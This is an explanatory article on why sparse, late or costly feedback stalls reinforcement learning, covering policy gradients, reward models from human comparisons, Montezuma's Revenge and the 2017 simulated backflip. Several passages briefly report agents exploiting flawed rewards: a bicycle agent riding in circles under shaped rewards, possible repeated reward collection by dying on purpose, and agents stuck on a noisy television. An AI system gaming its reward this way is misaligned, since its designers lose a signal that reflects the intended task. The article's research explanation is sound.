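# The exploration problem in learning from human feedback: why sparse or slow feedback makes reinforcement learning stall

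## What feedback does in trial-and-error learning, and what happens without it

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. The program acts, a person or another program scores the result, and a training procedure adjusts the learning program so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more frequent. Researchers have used reinforcement learning to train programs that play video games, control robots and solve mathematics problems, and companies use it to turn language models into chat assistants.

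In trial-and-error learning, a score can strengthen only behaviour that the program has already produced. If the desired behaviour never comes up, every attempt gets the same low score, and training has no basis for favouring one over another. This is the exploration problem, and it gets harder when the scores come from people, who need time to judge what a program does and can judge only a small share of it.

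The *agent* is the program that acts. Its *policy* is the rule, usually a neural network, that it uses to choose its next action; in a language model, the policy chooses the next word. An *attempt* is one complete run of the policy on a task (technical papers call it a rollout, a trajectory or an episode). The *reward* is the number that scores an attempt or a step of it. In a game, the reward can be the points. Elsewhere, a designer has to write a formula for it, which is often hard. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a household robot, for which nobody has a convincing formula. Reinforcement learning from human feedback uses people's judgements instead of a formula.

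An agent also has to divide its attempts between *exploitation*, which means choosing what has worked best so far, and *exploration*, which means trying behaviour whose value is unknown in order to learn about it. Suppose an agent has pulled one slot machine twenty times, winning three coins on average, and a second machine once, winning two. The first looks better, but one pull is weak evidence, and an agent that never goes back to the second machine will never find out whether it usually pays five.

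A common compromise is to take the best-looking action most of the time and a random action now and then. According to the monograph *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023), this works tolerably well for slot machines, where the lost reward grows like T^(2/3) over T pulls, compared with √T for better methods. When success requires a long sequence of right actions, its lost reward can grow exponentially with the sequence's length.

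### How an update works, and when it vanishes

The algorithms that made human feedback popular for language models adjust the policy by a *policy gradient*. A neural network's behaviour depends on its parameters, often billions of adjustable numbers. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning*, a chapter of an online textbook, splits the update into two factors. One is the direction in which the parameters would have to move to make an action likelier. The other is a number for how good the outcome was. The update multiplies the two and averages over a batch of attempts:

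change in parameters ∝ average of (R − b) × ∇ log π(attempt)

Here R is the attempt's reward, and π(attempt) is the probability the policy gave it. ∇ is the gradient, the direction in which the log-probability rises fastest. The baseline b is a reference level, commonly the average reward. The update makes attempts with rewards above b more likely and those with rewards below it less likely.

*What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's book on training language models, gives an example from group-based training, where the baseline is the average reward over several attempts at the same question. If four attempts earn 1, 0, 0 and 1, the average is 0.5. The two right answers get a weight of +0.5 and the two wrong ones −0.5, so the policy shifts towards the right answers. If all four attempts fail, the average and every weight are 0, so the update is 0. The same happens if all four succeed,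 which does no harm. But when all four fail, the policy is bad and has no way to improve, and changing the learning rate doesn't help because it only scales an update of zero.

Some algorithms take the baseline b from another source, such as a second network that predicts the reward. Then R − b may differ from zero even when all rewards are equal, so the parameters still change, but in no useful direction. If every attempt carries the same weight, the expected update is that weight times the average of ∇ log π over the policy's own distribution, which is exactly zero. This is because π × ∇ log π equals ∇π, and the probabilities of all possible attempts add up to 1 whatever the parameters are, so their gradients add up to 0. Any update from a finite batch is therefore noise. *Zero Collapse* (Kumar, Areyan Viqueira and Greenwald, 2026) reaches the same conclusion about learned baselines, whose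 contributions can fluctuate or cancel without pointing back to rewarded behaviour.

Kumar and colleagues also found that a policy can lose its signal partway through training. Their agent bids in repeated auctions, where it must bid above 5 to win and earns nothing if it loses. Higher winning bids cost more, so the most profitable bids are just above 5. The agents started with bids around 10, well above that threshold. In one configuration, all three runs improved, then dropped to near-zero reward and stayed there for the rest of the 500 rounds of training. Once nearly all bids lose, the policy can't recover until it happens to make a winning bid, which has become very unlikely.

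Rewards need not be exactly equal for the trouble to start. Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, proved that for any one prompt the size of the expected gradient is at most

6 × L × γ × (standard deviation of the reward)^(2/3)

where L is the length of the output and γ measures how strongly the network's output responds to its parameters. The average reward appears nowhere in this bound. A model whose answers are all about equally bad gets as weak a push as one whose answers are all about equally good. In three of the seven datasets of a text-generation benchmark, Razin and colleagues found many prompts of the bad kind, and reinforcement learning did little for them. Higher learning rates and more random sampling proved inadequate. A short phase of imitating good answers beforehand did help, and on some datasets it was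 enough to use 1% of the inputs to reach 96% of the reward that a full imitation phase allowed. Imitation escapes the problem because its gradient comes from an answer that somebody supplied, so the model does not have to find one first.

### A lock with ten choices

For example, a lock might require ten correct choices in a row, each from four options, and give only "open" or "not open" as feedback. It has 4^10 = 1,048,576 possible combinations, so a policy that chooses at random needs about 1.05 million attempts on average to open it once. If a person has to judge each attempt and takes 4 seconds to do so, one success takes about 1,165 hours of judging, or 29 working weeks. After 10,000 attempts, the chance of having seen a success is still below 1%.

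Until the agent finds the right combination, every reward is 0 and, with the batch average as baseline, every update is 0. Attempt number 500,000 therefore comes from the same policy as the first. Keeping a list of tried combinations and never repeating one would only halve the expected number of attempts.

If the person instead marks each choice separately as right or wrong, the agent can try the four options for the first position, keep the right one, and go on to the second. With four options at each of ten positions, this takes at most 40 tries, which the person can judge in less than three minutes at the same pace. The whole combination is as hard to guess as before and the person is no faster, but with separate marks the maximum number of tries is ten fours added together instead of multiplied.

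Bad luck in sampling is only part of the problem. Even an agent with the exact gradient, computed over all million combinations, would barely move, because the chance of opening the lock is the product of ten probabilities. For a random policy with the usual softmax output, the slope of that chance along the parameter for any one right choice is 0.75 × 4^(−10), or about 0.0000007. Once the other nine choices are certain, the slope for the last one is 0.19, about 260,000 times larger. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) shows more generally that a policy that never visits a rewarded state has zero gradient, however bad it is. It also shows that on a long enough chain of H steps with four actions each, a policy that gives the right action less than a one-in-four chance at every step has a gradient no larger than (1/3)^(H/4).

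The stall also occurs in Q-learning, which estimates the future reward of each action instead of adjusting a policy directly. *Is Q-learning Provably Efficient?* (2018) shows this with the "combination lock", an example it traces back at least to Koenig and Simmons. If the estimates start at zero, they stay at zero until the agent happens on the full correct sequence. *Explicit Explore-Exploit Algorithms in Continuous State Spaces* (2019) reports experiments on a somewhat more forgiving lock with 20 levels, where uniformly random play reaches the reward about once in a million attempts.

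Better exploration can beat these odds if the agent can see where it is. In the usual research version of the lock, a right choice leads to the next position and a wrong one to a dead end, so the agent can keep track of where it has been and head for places it hasn't explored. *Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* (2017) gives an example problem of size N that takes about 2^N attempts without such planned exploration and about N with it. In the worked example, the agent can't see its progress. All wrong combinations look the same, so any strategy must try at least half of the possible combinations on average.

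### From comparisons to a reward model

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, considered direct human reward "prohibitively expensive" for agents that need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. They instead trained a *reward model*, a network that uses a limited number of human judgements to predict how people would score new behaviour. A person watches two clips of the agent, each one to two seconds long, and picks the better one. The network learns from these choices, and the policy trains on the network's scores. The agent does not have to wait for the person, which Kaufmann and colleagues regard as key to making the approach practical.

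A formula named after the statisticians Bradley and Terry connects choices with scores. In the original form, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives it, each item has a positive strength p, and a judge prefers item A to item B with probability p(A) / (p(A) + p(B)). Writing each strength as the exponential of a score r, which may be any number, gives

P(A over B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

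For clips, r is the sum of the predicted rewards over the clip's steps. The chance that a clip is preferred depends only on the difference between the two scores. If the scores are equal, each clip has a 50% chance. A clip that scores 1 point higher than the other has a 73% chance, and one that scores 3 points higher has a 95% chance.

Training then adjusts the network to make its predictions fit the actual choices. It does so by minimising the cross-entropy loss, which for one comparison is

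loss = − m(A) × log P(A over B) − m(B) × log P(B over A)

If the person picked A, m(A) is 1 and m(B) is 0. If the person called it a tie, both are one half. Christiano and colleagues discard pairs that the person could not compare. The slope of this loss with respect to A's lead is P(A over B) − m(A), and its size shows how much each answer changes the model. Suppose the model scores both clips equally and the person picks A. The slope is 0.5 − 1 = −0.5, so training raises A's score and lowers B's. If A already led by 3, the slope is only −0.05, because the model already gave A a 95% chance of being picked. If the person had picked B instead, the slope would be 0.95 and the correction would be strong.

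When a person compares two clips of failed attempts at the lock, they call a tie. If the model already scores the clips equally, the slope is 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 and nothing changes. If it scores them differently, training pulls the scores together. Either way, the answer contains no information about what an open lock looks like or which choices lead to one. A model that gives every clip the same score fits a collection of ties as well as any model can, and when the score is constant, the policy gradient vanishes. With random attempts, the person would go through about 524,000 pairs on average before the first one that includes an opened lock.

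When Christiano and colleagues replaced the human judge with a program that compared the clips' true scores, pairs of clips from games with rare points often tied at zero. They judged that ties still inform the reward model as long as they are not too common. A tie can add information when combined with a clear preference elsewhere in the data. For example, if clip A beats clip C, a tie between A and B implies that B also beats C.

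A judge who knows the combination could also avoid most of the ties by preferring the attempt with more right choices. Two random attempts would then have a winner about four times out of five, so the reward model could start learning long before any attempt succeeds. Similarly, Christiano and colleagues suggest that training on human feedback sometimes beat training on the true score because people may reward progress that the score leaves out.

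Learning from human feedback depends on people being able to see differences in quality. In *S-EPOA* (Mu, Luan and colleagues, 2024), people compared pairs of clips of simulated robots, and their choices matched the true ranking less often as the clips got closer in quality. A popular way of choosing pairs makes this problem worse. It involves training several reward models and asking people about the pairs on which the models disagree most, which under simplifying assumptions are the pairs closest in quality.

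*CLARIFY* (Mu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect with real labellers and a simulated walking robot. When disagreement determined which pairs they saw, labellers had a clear preference in 53% of pairs, and 67% of those preferences were correct. With a method that selects more distinct pairs, the figures were 63% and 87%. The experiments were small, with three runs of 100 labels for each method, but the direction of the difference fits the formula. Early in training, when everything the agent does is about equally poor, people answer less often and less reliably.

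### Rare, late and expensive feedback

"Too little feedback" can mean three things. Feedback is *rare*, or sparse, when it is the same for nearly all attempts and so hardly ever distinguishes better attempts from worse ones. The lock's feedback is rare in this sense, even though every attempt gets a result, because all combinations but one get the same result. Feedback is *late*, or slow, when it arrives long after the behaviour it judges, either because many more actions come in between or because the judge takes hours or days. It is *expensive* when each judgement takes a lot of human time, money or computation.

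Each of these problems can occur without the other two. If a machine that tests a million combinations a second replaces the person, the verdict is immediate and practically free, and the lock opens in about a second. With 20 choices instead of 10, the same machine needs almost 13 days on average, and with 30 choices more than 36,000 years. Faster checking makes a few more choices manageable, but each additional choice multiplies the search time by four.

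If the person still marks every choice but the marks arrive a week late, an agent that tries one option at a time might need 40 weeks. It can instead submit four whole attempts together, the first with option one at every position, the second with option two, and so on. When all 40 marks come back a week later, the agent knows the correct option at every position and can open the lock.

This trick works because the agent can plan its attempts without knowing the feedback on earlier ones. On-policy training does not allow that, since it uses only attempts produced by the current policy. If feedback is late, either the policy waits without updating, or it has changed since the attempt and the feedback concerns behaviour it may no longer show. Verma warns that large drift of this sort corrupts the update while the training statistics look normal.

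A reward model greatly reduces the human time that training requires. Christiano and colleagues needed human answers on less than 1% of the agent's interactions. Each answer took 3 to 5 seconds, so their experiments with real people took between 30 minutes and 5 hours of human time. But this saving doesn't help an agent if every clip of its behavior shows a failure.

Training with an *automatic checker*, a program that marks attempts right or wrong without a person, removes the expense and most of the delay of human feedback, but the checker can still mark every attempt wrong. In Verma's first serious run, a language model trained with an exact checker on a task far beyond its ability, and the reward stayed at 0.000 for 156 steps. Training began to progress when the model started with an easier task. A low reward alone does not prove that training has stalled. In a later run with a larger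 model, the reward was zero on 70% of the steps, and Verma nearly stopped the run before noticing that the model was learning steadily from the others.

Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, deliberately created a task on which learning stalls. A small language model had to find the path from the centre of a star-shaped network to a given tip. The star had ten arms of ten nodes each, and the model never produced a correct path. Its success rate stayed at zero under ordinary reinforcement learning and under three methods meant to help with hard problems.

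Two of the three methods score each step of reasoning by letting a model continue from that step and counting how often it succeeds. No continuation succeeded, so all steps scored the same. Prakash and Buvanesh then had stronger models generate the continuations for one of the methods. At least half of the step scores were now nonzero, but training still failed. They think this was because the stronger models were too different from the one being trained.

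Adding an equal number of smaller stars, with five arms of five nodes each, broke the stall without any change to the algorithm. The choice of easy problems mattered. Training on stars with only two arms taught the model to check two arms and then commit to an answer, and training on stars with two-node arms taught it to look the answer up directly. Neither habit helped on the large star, where the success rate stayed at zero.

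## Montezuma's Revenge: a game whose score random play almost never reaches

Montezuma's Revenge is a 1980s platform game for the Atari 2600 console. The player steers an explorer through underground rooms full of traps, collecting treasure and opening doors with keys. It is one of several dozen Atari games that researchers run in an emulator to test reinforcement learning. The game computes its own score immediately, so nobody has to judge the agent's play. Learning agents still stalled on it for years because the score hardly ever changes.

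### The first room

The first reward in the game is 100 points for picking up a key. *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration* (Salimans and Chen, 2018) divides the route to the key into five stages: down a ladder, down a rope, down a second ladder, over a moving skull and up a third ladder. *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (Lintunen and Machado, 2026) puts the length of this route at about 70 decisions. The player can then use the key to open a door at the top of the room for another 300 points.

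As with the combination lock, the chances of completing each stage multiply. Salimans and Chen report that random play earns a reward only about once every half a million steps, which is more than nine hours of play at the usual four frames per step and 60 frames per second.

In 2015 DeepMind published the deep Q-network (DQN), a neural network that learned to play many Atari games from the screen image. *Hierarchical Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kulkarni, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2016) reports that DQN scored 0 on Montezuma's Revenge. The best earlier system the paper cites averaged 4.16 points, which means it found the key in about one game in 25.

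In the 200 million frames DQN trained on, a random player would have picked up the key about 100 times, so the reward was not completely out of reach. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, point out that later agents reliably reached about 2,500 points without any special exploration method. They therefore doubt that poor exploration alone caused the early failures. An agent also has to learn from the few successes it has. Still, 2,500 points is only about half the average human score of 4,753.

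### Extra rewards for progress

One remedy is to reward the agent for getting closer to the key. Kulkarni and colleagues built a two-level agent. The upper level chose an object on the screen, such as a ladder or the key, as a goal, and the lower level earned a reward for reaching it. After about 4.3 million steps of training, the agent regularly fetched the key and opened a door, for about 400 points per game. But it relied on a custom-built object detector.

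Researchers call adding such rewards *reward shaping*, and it can teach the wrong behaviour. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and then ride it to a goal. At first they rewarded the agent for moving towards the goal but did not penalise it for moving away. It learned to ride in circles, because it earned rewards for half of every lap and was not penalised for the other half.

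Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which extra rewards are safe. The designer chooses a *potential* Φ, a function that gives each state of the game a number. For a move from state s to state s′, the agent then receives the extra reward

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor, a number of at most 1 by which a reward loses value for each step it lies in the future. The first move adds γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀) to the agent's total. The second adds γ × (γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)), which cancels the term γΦ(s₁). After T moves only γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀) is left. If the final state has potential 0, the extra rewards add up to −Φ(s₀), whatever the agent did in between, so they can't change which policy is best.

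For the bicycle, the potential could be minus the distance to the goal. With γ = 1, each metre towards the goal then adds as much reward as a metre away from it subtracts, so riding a full circle adds nothing. Ng and his co-authors also proved that any extra reward without this form (apart from rescaling the original reward) can make a worse policy score highest, unless the designer knows more about the environment. They traced several known shaping failures to rewards that lacked this form.

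The theorem guarantees that these rewards leave the best policy unchanged, but not that the agent will find it quickly. Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved that a learner with such rewards makes the same updates as one whose initial value estimates already include the potential. The potential is an initial guess at how good each state is, and a poor guess can slow learning down. Distance to the key would be a poor guess in the first room, because the explorer must climb down on the right before going left to the key. A potential that rises with each of the five stages would help, but whoever writes it has to know the route, and the first level alone has 24 rooms.

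### Rewards for novelty

An agent can also compute an intrinsic reward for reaching states it has rarely seen. Two attempts that both score 0 then usually have different total rewards, so the policy update is no longer zero. The classic method adds a bonus proportional to 1/√N, where N is the number of visits to a state. This fails in a video game because the exact same screen rarely appears twice, so nearly every count is 0.

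Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016), in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, replaced the count with an estimate. They trained a model that assigns a probability to every screen image. Let ρ be the probability of an image before the model trains on it, and ρ′ the probability after the model has trained on it once more. If the model worked by counting, ρ would be N/n and ρ′ would be (N + 1)/(n + 1), where n is the total number of images. Solving the two equations for N gives the *pseudo-count*

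N = ρ(1 − ρ′) / (ρ′ − ρ)

If seeing an image once more raises its probability from 0.0100 to 0.0101, its pseudo-count is 99. A larger increase means the image was less familiar. The agent's bonus was 0.05/√(N + 0.01), where N is the pseudo-count. The bonus was 0.5 for a completely new image and 0.005 for one with a pseudo-count of 99.

By 50 million frames, the agent was consistently passing through 15 of the 24 rooms, and by 100 million frames, one run was consistently scoring 6,600 points. Burda and colleagues list the method's average score as 3,700, which is below the human average.

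Burda and colleagues' own method, *random network distillation*, does without a probability model. It uses two neural networks that take the screen x as input. The target network f has random parameters that never change. The predictor network g trains to reproduce the target's output on the screens that the agent visits. The bonus is the predictor's squared error:

bonus(x) = ‖g(x) − f(x)‖²

Networks make smaller errors on inputs that resemble their training data, so the bonus is higher in new places than in familiar ones. Using only the bonus, without the game score, the agent consistently found more than half of the rooms. With both the score and the bonus, it averaged 8,152 points, compared with 2,497 for the same learning algorithm without the bonus. One run visited all 24 rooms and scored 17,500.

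The method needs no demonstrations, hand-made features or control over the emulator, but most of the experiments ran for 1.97 billion frames, which is more than a year of continuous play.

Burda and colleagues also kept separate estimates of future score and future novelty. The novelty estimate includes bonuses from after "game over", since otherwise the agent would lose all future bonuses by dying and become too cautious. The score estimate stops at "game over", because otherwise the agent could collect an early reward, die on purpose and restart to collect it again.

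Rewarding novelty did not reliably get the agent through the first level. The level has four keys and six doors, and each key works only once. To open the last two doors, the player has to leave two easier doors closed and give up the immediate points for opening them. The agent's bonus for saving keys was too small to make up for those points, and the agent rarely stumbled on this strategy.

### When novelty misleads

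A more obvious bonus would reward the agent when it fails to predict the next screen, but this creates the *noisy TV* problem. If the environment contains a television showing random static, the agent can't predict the next image, so its prediction error never falls and it can earn bonuses forever by watching.

Burda and colleagues found that an agent given a bonus for prediction errors could get stuck in Montezuma's Revenge. In their tests, the emulator sometimes repeated the agent's previous action instead of carrying out the new one. Researchers use these *sticky actions* to stop agents from memorising a fixed sequence of moves. The agent ended up going back and forth between two rooms. Near the boundary it could not predict whether its next step would take it across, so the bonus never ran out. It averaged 400 points. A bonus based on a random target network avoids this trap, because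 the network's output depends only on the current screen and a second network can in principle learn to predict it exactly. Random images can still keep the bonus high, however, if they never repeat.

Another approach rewards *learning progress*, the amount by which the prediction error falls after new experience. Static produces a large error that doesn't shrink, so it earns no reward. Burda and colleagues considered such methods to require too much computation at scale. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) presents a version that reached a non-trivial score on Montezuma's Revenge within 20 million steps, where random network distillation needed 50 million.

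### Starting close to the reward

Salimans and Chen used a single demonstration to set where the agent started playing, rather than training it to imitate the demonstration. They recorded about 15 minutes of play that scored 71,500 points, using a tool that let them rewind the game and correct mistakes. Training began near the end of the recording, so the agent had little of the game left to play. Once at least 20% of its attempts matched the demonstrator's score from that point on, they moved the starting point back a little. They repeated this until the agent was playing from the beginning.

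The combination lock shows why this helps. Suppose an attempt can start with the first nine choices correct. The agent then needs at most four tries to find the tenth. Next it starts with eight correct choices, tries the options for the ninth and fills in the tenth, which it now knows. The whole lock takes at most 40 tries, as it did when a person marked each choice. The tries get longer as the starting point moves back, so the agent makes up to 4 × (1 + 2 + … + 10) = 220 choices. This total grows with the square of the lock's length instead of exponentially. Salimans and Chen measured the same difference on a similar toy problem.

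An agent trained from a demonstration scored 74,500 in Montezuma's Revenge. It beat the demonstration by picking up more diamonds, and it used a reappearing key that the researchers hadn't known about. The best earlier result in the researchers' comparison was 41,098, from an agent that learned from YouTube videos of the game. Training used 128 graphics processors for two weeks and about 50 billion frames, or 26 years of play.

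The method also depends on being able to put the game into any state from the recording, which is easy in an emulator but usually impossible with a physical robot. The result was also fragile. Adding sticky actions, which training had not included, cut the average score to about 10,000. The method worked much less well on Gravitar and Pitfall!, two other Atari games.

### Returning before exploring

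*First return, then explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2020) presents Go-Explore, a method that needs no human demonstration. It addresses two weaknesses that the researchers saw in earlier methods. One is *detachment*, in which an agent can lose track of promising places. Once it has used up the novelty bonus on the way to an unexplored area, it has no incentive to return there. The other is *derailment*, in which the random actions meant for exploration also disrupt the agent's way back. An agent that acts at random 5% of the time will complete a known route of 70 decisions without a random action in only 3% of attempts.

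Go-Explore keeps an archive of the places it has reached and repeats four steps:

1. It picks a place from the archive, with a preference for promising ones.
2. It returns there by loading a saved state of the emulator.
3. It explores from there with random actions.
4. It adds every new place to the archive, and replaces an old entry if it has found a better or shorter way there.

To keep the archive manageable, the program shrinks each screen to a coarse image and treats screens that shrink to the same image as one place, or *cell*. This phase uses no policy, and it produces a list of actions that works only if the game responds identically every time. So in a second phase, Ecoffet and colleagues trained a policy with a modified version of Salimans and Chen's method. They used the best action sequences from ten searches as demonstrations and added sticky actions.

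The resulting policies averaged 43,791 points. When the researchers instead defined the cells by hand-chosen features (room number, position, level and keys held), the average rose about 40-fold to 1,731,645, above the human record of 1.2 million. *TopoExplore* (2026), a newer search method, still uses this kind of information for Montezuma's Revenge, reading it from the emulator's memory.

A test with a simulated robot arm, which had to put an object on a particular shelf, helps show how much of Go-Explore's success comes from returning and how much from the cells. Go-Explore was compared with an agent that had a count-based bonus and used the same cells. Both had the same information about which places were new, but only Go-Explore could jump back to them. After a billion frames, 50 times as many as Go-Explore's search had used, the other agent had found no reward. Go-Explore found successful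 sequences for all four shelves.

### Where exploration stood in 2026

Mhammedi and Cohan (2026), in *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization*, also search first and train a policy afterwards, but without an archive of cells. Many explorers play copies of the game in parallel, each repeating a random action for a few steps, with occasional changes. When one dies, it restarts from the leader's current state. The leader is the explorer with the most points or, if several are tied, the one in the most novel state, as measured by random network distillation. The search failed without this novelty measure.

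They compared their average scores with published results, all obtained without hand-made cells. MEME and BYOL-Hindsight are newer agents that learn from novelty bonuses. The human averages come from Burda and colleagues.

| | Montezuma's Revenge | Pitfall! | Venture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average human | 4,753 | 6,464 | 1,188 |
| Random network distillation (2018) | 8,152 | −3 | 1,859 |
| MEME (2022) | 9,429 | 7,821 | 2,583 |
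| BYOL-Hindsight (2023) | about 14,500 | about 16,200 | about 2,300 |
| Go-Explore, coarse images as cells | 43,791 | 6,954 | 2,281 |
| Mhammedi and Cohan (2026) | 196,312 | 101,972 | 6,436 |

On Montezuma's Revenge, the new method still scores far below Go-Explore with hand-chosen features, though on Pitfall! it nearly equals that version's score of 102,571. It also depends on some game-specific choices. Mhammedi and Cohan switched off the Pitfall! timer during the search, and in Montezuma's Revenge they added a rule to keep the search from exploiting a bug. Like Go-Explore, the search needs an emulator that can restore earlier states. Training the final policies took far more play than the search did.

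Progress is slower for agents that have to play one game from start to finish, without jumping back. Lintunen and Machado built such an agent, called Wayfarer. It teaches itself *options*, which are skills lasting many steps, such as moving right and down a ladder. It does this without needing points, by seeking out changes that happen slowly in its experience, like getting from one part of the game to another. Wayfarer can reach the key by chaining a handful of options learned in the first room. Without options, reaching the key takes about 70 separate decisions.

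Lintunen and Machado tested it on ten difficult Atari games, for 200 million frames each. On Montezuma's Revenge it outscored the three other agents but did not exceed the human reference score. On Pitfall! it learned to cross a deadly puddle and climb out of holes, but none of the four agents achieved a positive score.

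## The simulated backflip of 2017: a reward model in place of the human judge

Unlike Montezuma's Revenge, a backflip has no built-in score, so in 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind used one to test whether human judgement could supply the reward. They trained the hopper, a one-legged robot in a physics simulator. A person looked at about 900 pairs of short clips and chose the clip in each pair that came closer to a backflip. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the comparisons took less than an hour, while the policy practised for about 70 hours of simulated time. The hopper learned to flip, land upright and flip again.

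For comparison, the researchers also spent two hours writing a reward formula by hand. It multiplies backward rotation by a factor that grows with height. This formula also produced a backflip, but a less elegant one.

### The price of judging everything

Without a reward model, someone would have had to watch all 70 hours at normal speed, which is almost two working weeks. Atari games would have taken even longer. Christiano and colleagues trained each Atari agent for 50 million steps, or about 926 hours of play at 15 steps per second. Watching a single training run would take 23 working weeks and cost about $6,700 at the US minimum wage. The simulation normally runs much faster than real time, so it would also have to slow down for a person to follow it.

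The researchers instead collected 5,500 human comparisons per game. Each comparison showed two 25-step clips, so people saw at most 275,000 steps, or 0.55% of the total.

Christiano and colleagues estimated that about 5,000 answers took five hours of labour and cost $36, again at minimum wage. Renting a machine with one graphics processor for a day cost about $25. They concluded that reducing the number of comparisons further was already bringing diminishing returns. Even free answers would have cut the $61 total by only 59%.

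This balance depends on people answering each comparison in seconds. Gleave and Irving (2022) assumed in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* that comparing two text summaries takes five minutes. At that pace, 100,000 comparisons would take more than four years of full-time work.

### Three processes at once

The training system runs three processes in parallel:

1. The policy acts in the game or simulator, and a policy-gradient algorithm trains it to earn high scores from the reward model.
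2. A program picks pairs of clips from the policy's latest behaviour and sends them to a person, who answers "left", "right", "tie" or "can't tell".
3. Another program refits the reward model to the answers, using the Bradley-Terry formula, and passes the new version to the policy's training.

No process waits for the others, which avoids most of the problems with late feedback. A comparison that arrives an hour late is still an accurate judgment of which clip was better, so the reward model can learn from it. But it may concern behaviour that the agent has since dropped, so in the Atari experiments the reward model trained only on the latest 3,000 comparisons.

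Using a reward model creates a different difficulty for the policy, because the reward for the same behaviour changes whenever the model changes. Christiano and colleagues chose policy-gradient methods because these cope fairly well with changing rewards. For the simulated robots, they also adjusted a bonus for varied actions, since the algorithm they used there can otherwise explore too little when the reward changes.

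They asked most of their questions early. On the robots, a quarter of all comparisons showed clips from an untrained policy that moved at random. On Atari the first 500 did, and the reward model trained on those before the policy began to learn, so that an untrained reward model would not push the policy into habits it could not undo. After that the rate of questions fell roughly in proportion to

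5,000,000 / (T + 5,000,000)

where T is the number of steps so far. By this formula, about half of the remaining questions fall in the first quarter of training. The rest are there to keep the reward model up to date as the agent reaches new situations.

People also sometimes press the wrong key, even when one clip is obviously better. The Bradley-Terry formula gives such a mistake a probability near zero, so a single one can distort the model a good deal. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that 10% of answers are random, which keeps the predicted chance of any answer between 5% and 95%.

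The researchers also removed other hints about the task. Normally an episode ends when the robot falls over or the player dies, so an agent can learn something about what to avoid even if it never sees a reward. They removed these endings and blacked out the score on the Atari screen.

### Robots and Atari games

Christiano and colleagues also tested reward models on eight standard robot tasks, such as running, swimming and balancing a pole. Unlike the backflip, each of these tasks has a reward formula, so they could hide it from the agent and then measure how much worse the agent did with a reward model than with the true reward. With 700 human comparisons, the agents nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on the true reward in all eight tasks.

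A program also served as a judge by comparing the clips' true rewards. With 1,400 of its answers, agents did slightly better than agents that received the true reward directly. The researchers tentatively suggest that the reward model gives credit to any behaviour that is usually followed by high reward. If so, the model also shortens the wait between a good action and its reward.

Each task was run only once with human feedback, and a member of the team gave that feedback on two of the eight tasks. On most tasks, human answers ranged from half as useful as the program's to equally useful. On the four-legged "ant" task, human feedback worked clearly better. The people giving it were told to prefer clips in which the ant stood upright, and this turned out to help it learn to move.

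The team also taught two more behaviours that no existing reward described. A running robot learned to move forward on one leg from 800 comparisons. A car in the racing game Enduro learned to stay level with other cars, instead of passing them, from about 1,300 comparisons. The researchers made the comparisons for these behaviours and the backflip themselves, so the "under an hour" of feedback came from people who knew the system well.

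The hopper started from random movement, so a reward of 1 for a completed backflip and 0 for everything else would have been as uninformative as the combination lock's, and training could have stalled. Instead, the person judged which of two clips was *closer* to a backflip, and one clip can be closer even when neither shows a flip.

A hopper's random movements may not differ much in how closely they resemble a backflip. In *Learning from Observations Using a Single Video Demonstration and Human Feedback* (Gandhi, Oates and colleagues, 2019), people rated how similar such movements were to a video of a backflip, on a scale from 1 to 5, and a large share got a 1. The team then trained hoppers with 350 human answers each, 200 of them about random behaviour. The hopper trained on comparisons did one backflip in eight seconds and the one trained on similarity ratings did two, but the latter had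 an advantage because its reward model could use the video as an example of the goal.

Results on the seven Atari games were more mixed. With 3,300 answers from the program, agents matched or came close to ordinary reinforcement learning on Pong and BeamRider. They learned Seaquest and Q\*bert more slowly, and on Space Invaders and Breakout they improved a lot but never caught up. Agents trained on human answers usually did as well as those trained on the program's answers, or slightly worse. Christiano and colleagues suspect the human answers were less effective because contractors made labelling mistakes, disagreed with each other, and worked uneven hours, which bunched the answers around a few stages of training.

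### Enduro and Q\*bert

In Enduro the player has to overtake other cars, and an agent that steers at random rarely does. The policy-gradient algorithm learned little from the true score. The program's comparisons didn't help either, because they contain no information beyond the score. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) lists the 2017 agent's result with these comparisons as 0.

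Human contractors helped the agent learn because they tended to prefer any clip that showed progress towards passing a car, even if the agent didn't pass it. The agent they trained beat the one trained on the true score. This is reward shaping again, with a contractor's sense of progress in place of a designer's potential function. It lacks the guarantee that potential functions offer, and Ibarz and colleagues later saw agents get stuck in pointless repetition because of well-meant human shaping.

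An agent can learn Enduro without human help. Ibarz and colleagues replaced the policy-gradient algorithm with a version of DQN, and their agent scored between 1,400 and 1,600 using comparisons made by a program. So the stall came from the combination of the game's score and the learning algorithm, and human feedback was one way to avoid it.

By contrast, human answers worked less well than the program's in Q\*bert, where the player hops around a pyramid of cubes to change their colours. With the program's answers, the agent eventually played about as well as with the true score, but with human answers it never got past the first level. The agent could evidently learn to play well, so exploration can't be the whole explanation. Christiano and colleagues think that short clips of Q\*bert may be confusing to watch.

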